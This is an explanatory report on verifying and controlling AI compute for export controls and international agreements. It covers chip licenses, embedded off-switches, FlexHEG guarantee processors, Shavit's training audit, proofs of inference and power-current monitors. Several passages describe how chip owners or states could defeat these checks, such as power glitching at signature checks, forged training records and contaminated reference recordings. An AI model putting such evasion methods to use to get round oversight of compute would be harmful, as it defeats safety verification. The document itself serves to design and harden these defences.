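These chips are most vulnerable to physical attacks. An attacker can install altered firmware and then disturb the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the signature check. Without the right protections, the chip may wrongly accept the firmware. Isolated execution also has a history of failures. For example, researchers have repeatedly found ways around Intel's SGX, a version for ordinary processors.

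The designers of these functions expected attacks from a cloud company's customers, who rent its machines and might try to spy on each other. The company itself holds the chips and wants the protections to work. Under export controls or a treaty, the chip's owner may be the one trying to defeat them.

### Licenses that run out

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed adding a hardened security module to every high-end data center AI chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware was up to date and its operating license, if the rules required one, was current. Some commercial software similarly stops working when the customer's license expires.

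The main near-term purpose was export control. The United States could sell chips to a somewhat risky customer and refuse to renew the licenses if the chips disappeared. It could then aim its controls at particular users and uses, and American chipmakers would lose fewer sales than they do under broad restrictions.

How much physical protection the module needs depends on whether its owner would cheat openly or only in secret. Tamper evidence, such as a seal that shows damage, can deter an owner who would cheat only in secret, as long as inspectors sometimes check for it. It does little against an owner who cheats openly, so the chip then has to disable itself when someone attacks it.

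Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, a firmware update could add an early version of the license to exported chips. They suggested that the Commerce Department encourage chipmakers to do the work by promising them access to certain export markets. That December, CNAS (2024) also recommended exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

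Petrie worked out a minimal version of the license that needs no new hardware. The method, offline licensing, works even on chips with no internet connection, because the owner can pass on the license as a small file. The chip then follows four steps:

1. When it starts up or uses up a license, it looks in its memory for a new one.
2. It checks that the license is for this particular chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
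3. It records the number as used and adds the license's allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until someone supplies another license.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, and gives an example of a license for 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last just under a week. A regulator can therefore shut down a smuggled chip by not renewing its license. A command to switch off would be less reliable, because the smuggler could block it. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which a chip with an expired license drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

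The chip has to record used licenses in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each license uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licenses that last 18 days each to cover five years. Longer licenses use less memory but let a stolen chip run for longer.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could build a robust version in about six months and that it could reach chips, including those already sold, within a year. But the owners of existing chips would have to install the update. Honest companies might install it to keep their warranties or their access to future chips, but smugglers would have no reason to.

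The method also depends on a few secrets and checks. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write unlimited licenses, though a chip could require signatures from two of three regulators. Attackers could keep exploiting a flaw in one signed version of the firmware on every chip that could still run that version. A smuggler might also get licenses by lying on the application.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept such weaknesses. They see firmware licensing as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. By that standard, a license that stops most smugglers is worth having even if a few sophisticated ones defeat it.

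### Limits on links between chips

Another proposal would let chips run freely in small groups but make them hard to combine into large clusters. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a version called "Fixed Set" in 2024. According to Ansari, chips in an authorized group, or pod, would communicate at full speed with each other but slowly with all other chips. One proposal that came out of a BIS request for comment would limit communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 900 for the H100's fastest links.

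A customer could use such a pod to run a chatbot, because serving users takes little traffic between pods, but would struggle to link hundreds of them for frontier training. A government might therefore allow sales it would otherwise block.

Exchanging the 144 gigabytes of results for a 72-billion-parameter model takes about a sixth of a second at 900 gigabytes per second. At 1 gigabyte per second, it takes 2.4 minutes, which is much too slow to repeat after every training step. But if that limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 72 chips could divide the data among them and finish in about two seconds, so a regulator would have to limit the traffic of the whole pod.

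Training methods that need less communication weaken the limit further. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model built on three continents, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Each exchange would be about 20 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which takes 20 seconds at the proposed limit, so the limit would barely have slowed the run. A model with a trillion parameters would need 33 minutes per exchange. The limit could therefore still slow the training of the largest models, unless developers find ways to exchange less data or exchange it less often.

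Petrie and Aarne describe how chips could enforce the limit by encrypting their outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. They estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. But no current chip has a built-in limit of this kind, and Ansari found no analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

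### Off-switches spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. Attackers would face thousands of targets, instead of the single target presented by a license check in firmware.

Every block checks its own license. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorizer. The authorizer signs the number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the operation it controls, and the chip can no longer compute correctly. The random number changes each time, so an old license can't be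 reused. The block contains no secret key for an attacker to extract.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add defenses against attacks, such as those that measure the circuit's power use. Even if each block were ten times larger, they would use 5% of the chip's transistors, which chipmakers would notice but could probably accept.

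To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A focused ion beam, the usual tool for editing circuits, is mostly too coarse for the features of the newest chips. Petrie would also mix several types of block, so that an attacker couldn't unlock them all by exploiting a flaw in one encryption method.

One type needs no encryption. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for the next license. That would take up to 34 million guesses, or about a year if the block accepts one per second.

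Running the licensing system would be a large job. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block needs two licenses a day. The authorizer would have to sign about 23,000 licenses every second unless it found a way to combine them. If someone destroyed every copy of its private keys, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places and issuing licenses that last for days in case the network fails.

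The design is meant mainly to defend against a non-state group running a secret, billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 chips or more. It has not been built, and chipmakers would have to include it in a new chip from the start.

### FlexHEG

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would give a chip a separate processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules. This is meant to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones, which an off-switch can't do. David Dalrymple developed the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware.

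Dalrymple wanted chips to enforce the rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know where they were or who owned them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, he and three co-authors concluded that early versions couldn't work this way. A chip can't detect malicious intent, for example, and nobody could trust a new device enough to forgo occasional inspections, which would require a registry of owners and locations.

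**The guarantee processor** would sit between the AI chip and everything else. All data and instructions would pass through it, so it could record, encrypt or block them. It would be small and simple enough for outsiders to examine, and its design would be public. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell chip. It could then repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations to check that the chip did what its owner claimed.

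**The secure enclosure** protects both processors. A mesh of fine wires in its walls can reveal a break through a change in the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures, radiation or voltages, and a battery keeps them running when the chip has no power. If the mesh or the other sensors detect an attack, the enclosure erases the private key so that the chip can no longer sign claims. It could also destroy the chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

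Cooling makes the enclosure hard to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the wall has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design and install, but technicians couldn't open it to replace a failed chip, and an attacker who broke into it would reach many chips at once.

In April 2025, only four products had the top rating for tamper resistance under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. They protect small security processors, not AI chips. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could.

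As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne would accept an added cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if it had strong political support. These are targets, since nobody has built a complete system.

### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only with the right signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a basic arrangement in which several major states or groups of states must all sign every change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks.

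If every approver must agree to a rule change, one group of states can't write rules that hurt another. But a new restriction has to wait until the approver least worried about AI accepts it. The alternative is to let a supermajority decide. If a change needs 7 of 10 votes, a state must hold at least 4 to block it alone. The others might slow down the chips of a state with fewer votes, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

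The expiry date creates a different problem, because an approver could threaten to shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current rules. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. If two of three approvers had to sign, any two could demand concessions from the third. Keeping each approver's key in a device that can't sign two conflicting versions might be a partial solution, but nobody has worked out the details.

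Chips could also fall back to a permanent set of basic permissions instead of locking. These permissions might allow any computation on a small cluster, or the use of particular models that the approvers had declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the set to a bill of rights. It would be difficult to design well, because the approvers couldn't reliably correct mistakes in it later.

Owners could also use FlexHEG voluntarily, to prove claims about what their chips have done or to bind themselves to a limit for a fixed period. Voluntary use would give governments less power over the chips than compulsory rules would.

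### A cap on training compute, step by step

Suppose the approvers ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer starts a run on 100,000 H100s. The cluster would reach the cap in about a month. Each chip would by then have performed only 10²¹ FLOP, so a guarantee processor that watched one chip would notice nothing. The processors have to combine their counts, and Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do it:

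1. The developer turns every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The processor adds to the count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already in the log, it keeps the higher count.
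5. If an operation would push the total in the log above 10²⁶, the processor blocks it.

Keeping a separate count for each chip stops the chips from counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips exchanged only totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

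A developer might try to cheat by stopping just below the cap, saving the model, restarting the chips, and loading the model as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could refuse large amounts of new data unless an auditor had approved it or the developer could prove it was at least three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or well over two years.

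The logs would still miss some computation. In reinforcement learning, a chip might generate thousands of failed attempts and send none of them to other chips, whose logs would then not include that work. The European Commission's guidelines seem to count such attempts toward the EU threshold, so the hardware total could be lower than the legal one.

A developer could also train several models below the cap and combine them into a larger system. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, such a system would probably be weaker than a single model of the same total size, so the approvers could compensate by lowering the cap. Once a model leaves FlexHEG chips, someone can train it further on ordinary ones. The rules could forbid that for large models by allowing them to run only on approved FlexHEG devices.

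### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 mechanisms for governing compute and rated how close each was to use. Some received more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls, rough monitoring of electricity use |
| Near-term engineering | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
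| Needs research and development | Compute meters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | Start switches that several parties control, link limits built into chips |

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, such as compute meters and proof of training, are among the least mature. Most mechanisms available now work best when a government has legal power over the companies. For instance, a cloud company's billing records are useful to its own government, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them. Physical inspections can be used now and have a long history in arms control, but inspectors can't watch every chip all the time.

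Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than hardware tests and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so some ratings may understate what companies can do. For example, Ansari rated software location checks as near-term in April 2026, and by November Nvidia was planning to require some overseas customers to use its own version. The lower ratings are harder to dispute, because nobody has publicly shown a working off-switch or a complete FlexHEG device.

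Ansari also warns that governments can require these features in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them. If China or others build competitive factories first, the features may arrive too late to cover the chips that matter.

### Older chips and slow replacement

Even a finished design would take years to have an effect, because developers would keep using the chips they already had. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to the leading chip designs would take one to four years. The old chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier training. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the old chips would become obsolete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

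Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Because new chip designs could hardly have met that date, they also looked at equipment that companies could add to existing servers, such as a guarantee processor that plugs into a spare slot or replaces the network card. Amazon already uses its own network cards to separate customers from each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying what data centers do seems possible within a few years, partly by installing special-purpose hardware in them. But added equipment is easier for an attacker to detach than a circuit inside the chip.

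Older chips without these features would soon be a small share of the world's computing power. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, everything sold by the end of 2025 would make up only 6% of it three years later. But the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of them could match Grok 4's training compute in about ten weeks. Better algorithms would also make the same chips more useful each year. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that an international body register AI chips without the features and watch for anyone stockpiling them.

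### When a state holds the chip

A company that wants to avoid license fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in software. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with this. A well-funded criminal group might also interfere with a chip's power supply or measure its emissions to extract secret data. A state has laboratories that can open chips and read and alter their circuits.

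Physical attacks are slow, and the total cost grows with the number of chips. Suppose it cost $100,000 to unlock one H100. No smuggler would pay that for a chip that sold for about $34,000. But a state that wanted 10,000 unrestricted chips would have to spend $1 billion, which it might consider acceptable. Nobody knows the real cost per chip, so it's hard to say how much protection an enclosure would give against a determined government.

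The number of chips an attacker needs also depends on the goal. A secret training run takes thousands, but copying a model may require breaking into only one device that holds it.

Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than following the rules, and attacks by states leave evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle, since their seals and cameras can reveal that a government has diverted uranium but can't physically stop it. This standard seems achievable, but it requires a government to let inspectors in, so it would help enforce a treaty with China more than it would help control chips already smuggled there.

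A software flaw would be more dangerous than any physical attack, because a state could use it to unlock all its chips almost at once while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only checks what chips do could be more stable than one that controls them. With checks alone, the other sides could respond immediately if one side broke the agreement.

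A state could also tamper with chips during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one device in a thousand and compare its circuits with the approved design. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and if 3,000 were, a 95% chance. Rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor and put both in every device, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.

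These mechanisms do not restrict a state that makes chips without them. ChinaTalk estimates that China already gets nearly a third of its computing power from its own chips. An American requirement would not apply to Huawei's factories, so an agreement that relied on these mechanisms would also need inspectors in every factory able to make advanced chips.

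## Verifying what chips are used for

An inspector in a data center can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. Training a forbidden model takes the same hardware as training a permitted one, and only the code and data differ. The owner could prove what the chips were used for by handing over the code, the data and the finished model, but these are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and no government would want a rival's inspectors to copy them. Researchers working on workload verification are looking for ways to show, without revealing the models or data, that no forbidden training took place.

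The owner also has to show that the chips weren't used for anything prohibited. A truthful record of one permitted training run doesn't show what the same chips did the following week. Most proposals therefore resemble a financial audit. The owner declares what the chips have done, and the inspector checks that the declarations are true and account for all the work the chips could have done.

### Shavit's protocol

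Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an audit of this kind for training. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.) The design assumes an owner that will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. It has six steps:

1. **The chips keep a log.** At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly freezes its work and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only a piece of it. The snapshot goes into the owner's own storage. The log keeps only a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot and that doesn't reveal the weights.
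2. **The owner keeps a training record.** It contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of the record.
3. **The inspector samples chips.** A registry lists who owns which chips. The inspector picks some at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads their logs.
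4. **The owner explains each snapshot.** For every hash in the log, the owner must point to the training record that produced those weights.
5. **The inspector repeats parts of the training.** Starting from one checkpoint, the inspector reruns the recorded steps up to the next and compares the result with the saved version. This happens on a small "trusted cluster", which both sides trust and which has no outside connections.
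6. **The inspector checks the rules.** On the same cluster, programs measure how much compute the run took, what kind of data it used, or how well the model does on agreed tests. Only the results leave the cluster.

The snapshots work as fingerprints because the same data and settings produce nearly the same weights every time, and almost no other combination would produce them. The snapshots have to be taken at random times, or the owner could have harmless weights in memory whenever one was due.

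Signed reports from the chips could replace many of the visits if the owner were an ordinary company. Shavit considers visits necessary if the owner is a state, because a state could break a chip's security features by physical attack and inspectors would need to look for the damage. An owner that doesn't want inspectors in its data center could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

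### How many chips to inspect

One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a training run, so the odds follow the same kind of formula as the search for missing chips. If the run used n chips, and each has a chance s of being in the inspector's sample, the chance of picking at least one is:

**1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

If inspectors sample each chip with a probability of 0.5%, or one chip in 200, they have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching a run on 1,000 chips by sampling at least one of them. For a run on 100 chips, the chance is only 39%.

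The chip must also have taken a snapshot during the run. Shavit assumes one every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. This lowers the 99.3% to 99.1%. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps a cheater, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips in use, each three times as fast as an H100, having a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock equals 30 million H100s, and 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the estimate is still about the right size.

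Larger training runs take proportionally fewer inspections to catch. By the same formula, catching runs the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 4,600 inspections a year, which five people could do.

The stated odds apply only to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit shows nothing illegal. A regulator could compensate by setting the limit at half the size it cares about.

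### The false record

Shavit left the fifth step partly unsolved. An owner that has trained a forbidden model might invent a harmless training record that appears to lead to the same weights. Computer scientists had already developed a similar check, called proof of learning, that lets a developer show it trained a model someone else claims to own. Others soon found ways to fool it. A version for arms control is even harder to develop, because the cheater knows the true record and might use more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

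Some rules make forgery harder. They could require the owner to start every run from weights produced by a known random number generator, so that it can't pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start. They could also require it to commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

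Developers have no obvious way to commit to their data in advance when they use reinforcement learning, because much of that data is generated during training. This problem matters more now than it did in 2023.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to specify which jobs a chip's firmware should log. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner allowed to be monitored.

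### Repeating a sample of the work

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, but repeating a sample can be enough to detect false segments. If a tenth of the segments between checkpoints are false, an inspector who repeats 30 segments at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment.

Checking even a sample of a training run can take a lot of work. If Meta had saved a checkpoint every hour during the 68-day Llama 3.1 405B run, the weights alone would have filled 1.3 petabytes. Meta used 16,384 H100s, so a trusted cluster of 128 would need more than five days to repeat the training between two checkpoints. With a checkpoint every minute, this would take about two hours, but the checkpoints would fill nearly 80 petabytes. To avoid this trade-off, Shavit suggests that the owner save few checkpoints and recompute the ones in between when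 the inspector asks for them.

Repeating a computation may also give a slightly different result even if the owner is honest. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software, how the work is divided among chips, and how many requests the system processes together. Over thousands of training steps, these differences grow. An inspector must accept results that are close to the original, so a cheater's false result might pass if it is close enough.

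Inference is easier to repeat than training, because the weights don't change and each answer is a short, separate computation. If the owner records the number of requests in each batch, and the inspector knows the hardware and software, the repeated answer can match the original bit for bit.

*TOPLOC* describes a check that uses fewer resources and tolerates rounding differences. As the model generates text, the system saves a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results, which the checker later compares with its own calculation. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would store about 8 terabytes of fingerprints daily. Checking is much faster than generating the text, since a model must generate one token at a time but can process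 a finished text in a single pass.

The checker needs the model's weights and the user's text for this. An ordinary customer can't access the weights of a closed model, but a trusted cluster could hold both the weights and the text under an agreement between governments.

### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The best-known kind for this purpose is the zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly. Anyone can check it quickly, and it reveals nothing about the secret inputs. A model's owner would first publish a commitment, a code that ties the owner to one set of weights without disclosing them. The owner could then attach to each answer a proof that it came from those weights.

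In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to protect customers, who can't currently tell whether a company or an attacker has substituted another model. It adds that proofs of inference could also help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the prototype produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a large model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on one H100. But proving takes far longer than the inference itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives 71 to 93 times, relative to the time the chips need to process a text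 in one pass. Generating a text takes longer than processing it, so the multiple for a generated answer is probably lower.

Sampling would make this affordable. Suppose a company had to commit to all its answers and then prove a random 0.1% of them. At 80 times the cost of inference, the proofs would add about 8% to its bill. If it had used a forbidden model for 5,000 answers, there would be a 99.3% chance that the sample included at least one of them, which the company couldn't prove.

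A more basic difficulty is that these proof systems work with whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers. FlashProve therefore proves a whole-number version of the model, which Song calls a "surrogate". The surrogate may produce a different token from the real service when the text is long or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest company then has no valid proof to offer.

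Song proposes leaving the service as it is and proving random pieces of the real computation afterward, with an allowance for rounding. In tests on five models, the check accepted all of the roughly 3.8 million pieces of honest computation. Under its default settings, however, a company could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would make the proofs take between six and seven times as much work. *Sable* (2026) instead runs the model itself on whole numbers, and the proof matches the model's calculation exactly. A single proof of 16,384 tokens involves several terabytes of data, so the program has to discard most of it and compute it again when needed.

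All of these systems prove inference. Nobody has produced such a proof for the training of a frontier model.

Proofs and repeated samples test only the work that the owner has declared, so an inspector still has to find out whether the chips did anything else. Even a small error in this check could miss a large training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month at 40% utilization. If the inspector can account for this only to within 5%, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month could go unnoticed, more than DeepSeek-V3.2 took to train.

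### Sensors outside the chip

One way to look for undeclared work is to measure a chip's electrical current, which the owner's software can't falsify. The current rises and falls with the chip's work, and a sensor around the supply cable can record it without the owner's help.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a chip while it was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings and used it to flag anything that looked different. An inspector using this method therefore doesn't need examples of forbidden work or a list of the tricks an owner might try.

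| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Short stretches of forbidden training, with and without five kinds of disguise | At least 99.9% flagged |
| 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference | All detected, after a median of 3.0 seconds |
| 8.8 hours of declared work | One false alarm |
| Reference recording with the idle periods missing | Alarm on for 99.97% of declared idle time |
| Reference recording that secretly included training | Could miss hidden training without raising any alarm |

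The last result is the most serious because nobody would notice the failure. An inspector would have to supervise the reference recording, or make one by running the declared work on a trusted machine.

False alarms are another obstacle to using the method in a real data center. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be quite different. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands at once. That might work well, but it needs testing on a whole cluster.

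Kimpson's method also can't distinguish permitted from forbidden training, because it treats all training as forbidden. The electrical current a chip draws reveals what kind of work the chip is doing, but probably very little about the data or the purpose.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores four ways to judge remotely how busy a chip is, based on the time and memory it needs for set tasks. The methods are meant for cases where the inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.

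### Six layers of verification

Each of these methods can fail, so an agreement would need several of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues work out how to combine them. They start with four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

- The declared work really took place as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centers did no large undeclared work.
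- No large undeclared clusters exist.

A cheater will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If an inspector would catch three of the false claims 99% of the time but would find a secret cluster only 20% of the time, the cheater will build a secret cluster, and the system as a whole will have about a 20% chance of catching them. Better proofs of inference would barely raise that chance.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, confirm all four claims without the other layers.

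| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they do | Most detailed view of the work | Both sides must trust the chips; insecure ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices read the data that chips exchange | Can fit existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total work, and secure computers repeat samples | Can fit existing chips | Technical problems remain; needs trusted clusters |
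| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare answers | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect evidence | A state can do it alone | Others can't easily check the findings |

Attestation, described earlier, belongs to the chip layer, while FlexHEG devices that sit beside the chip are a strong form of network tap.

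Verification layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six layers has a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%. If they all relied on the same firmware, one flaw could defeat them together, and six layers would be no better than one. If a flaw disabled only the three technical layers, the other three would still have an 87.5% chance of detecting the violation. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often any layer would succeed.

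Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". The technical layers do seem largely independent of those that depend on people, but whistleblowing and interviews are less clearly independent of each other, because both fail if only a few loyal employees know the secret. If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that the inspector will hear of it. If five people know, the chance is under 10%.

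The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some pieces already work on a small scale. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has used the protected areas in existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

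All six layers are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The power used by smaller jobs could fall within a power meter's margin of error, and a handful of people can keep such jobs secret.

### Inference only, or training as well?

In 2026, researchers began to argue about which kind of work to verify first. Under an inference-only agreement, monitored chips could run approved models but not train new ones. The alternative is to permit training within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and check that developers respect them.

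In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in prioritizing inference. For example, the AI 2040 plan would begin with inference-only verification and add verified training later.

That order makes technical sense. An approved model is a fixed file, and an inspector can rerun it to check any single answer, or request proof of that answer. Nobody has to decide whether a particular training run is acceptable. The most advanced prototypes also fit this rule best, since FlashProve covers only inference and Kimpson's monitor treats any training as a violation. Verifying training would require a reliable defense against false records, which has been missing since 2023.

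Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't call it useless or want researchers to go straight to verifying training. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

A government might accept a limit on the largest training runs but refuse an inference-only rule, which would ban training completely. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, and much of that work would have to stop under such a rule. The rule would also stop the training that developers use to correct faults in existing models, and many experiments on how to make models safer. If the only mature verification tools were for inference, the government could not check the agreement it was willing to make.

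The boundary between training and inference is also unclear, because reinforcement learning consists partly of inference. An approved model could write millions of attempts at a set of problems in a monitored data center. These would all pass inspection, and someone could then use them to train another model elsewhere. Enforcing an inference-only agreement would therefore still require finding undeclared clusters, and perhaps tracking where large volumes of output go.

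Verifying inference and verifying training share many requirements, including trusted clusters, ways to repeat sampled work, and a count of how much computation each chip could have done. Starting with inference would have few drawbacks if researchers built these parts so that they could later handle training, but it would be a mistake to treat proofs of inference as most of the solution.

### From prototypes to data centers

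*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. But their readiness depends on the operator cooperating. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case that matters most for a treaty between major powers.

Much of the remaining work is practical. Engineers still have to design or choose network taps and sensors, build tamper-resistant enclosures, and set up clusters that rival governments both trust. They also need accurate models of how much power a declared job should use, so that inspectors can detect undeclared work from power readings. Independent teams then need to attack the complete system, since a method that works alone may fail when combined with another.

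The field is small but growing. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls verification an "orphaned problem" that many influential people had noticed but nobody had organized to solve. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to work on it, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research group FAR.AI. They discussed methods including cryptographic proofs, repeated computation and sensors.

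David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to stop AI training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. David, who isn't an expert in the field, sees verification tools as a way to let those data centers run again. On this view, better tools would make an agreement more likely because governments would give up less to keep it.

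## International agreements and slowdowns built on compute

An international agreement to limit AI needs something inspectors can count, and most of the detailed proposals have settled on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under monitoring, which involves three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules
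- bringing all new chips under monitoring
- finding existing chips that someone has hidden

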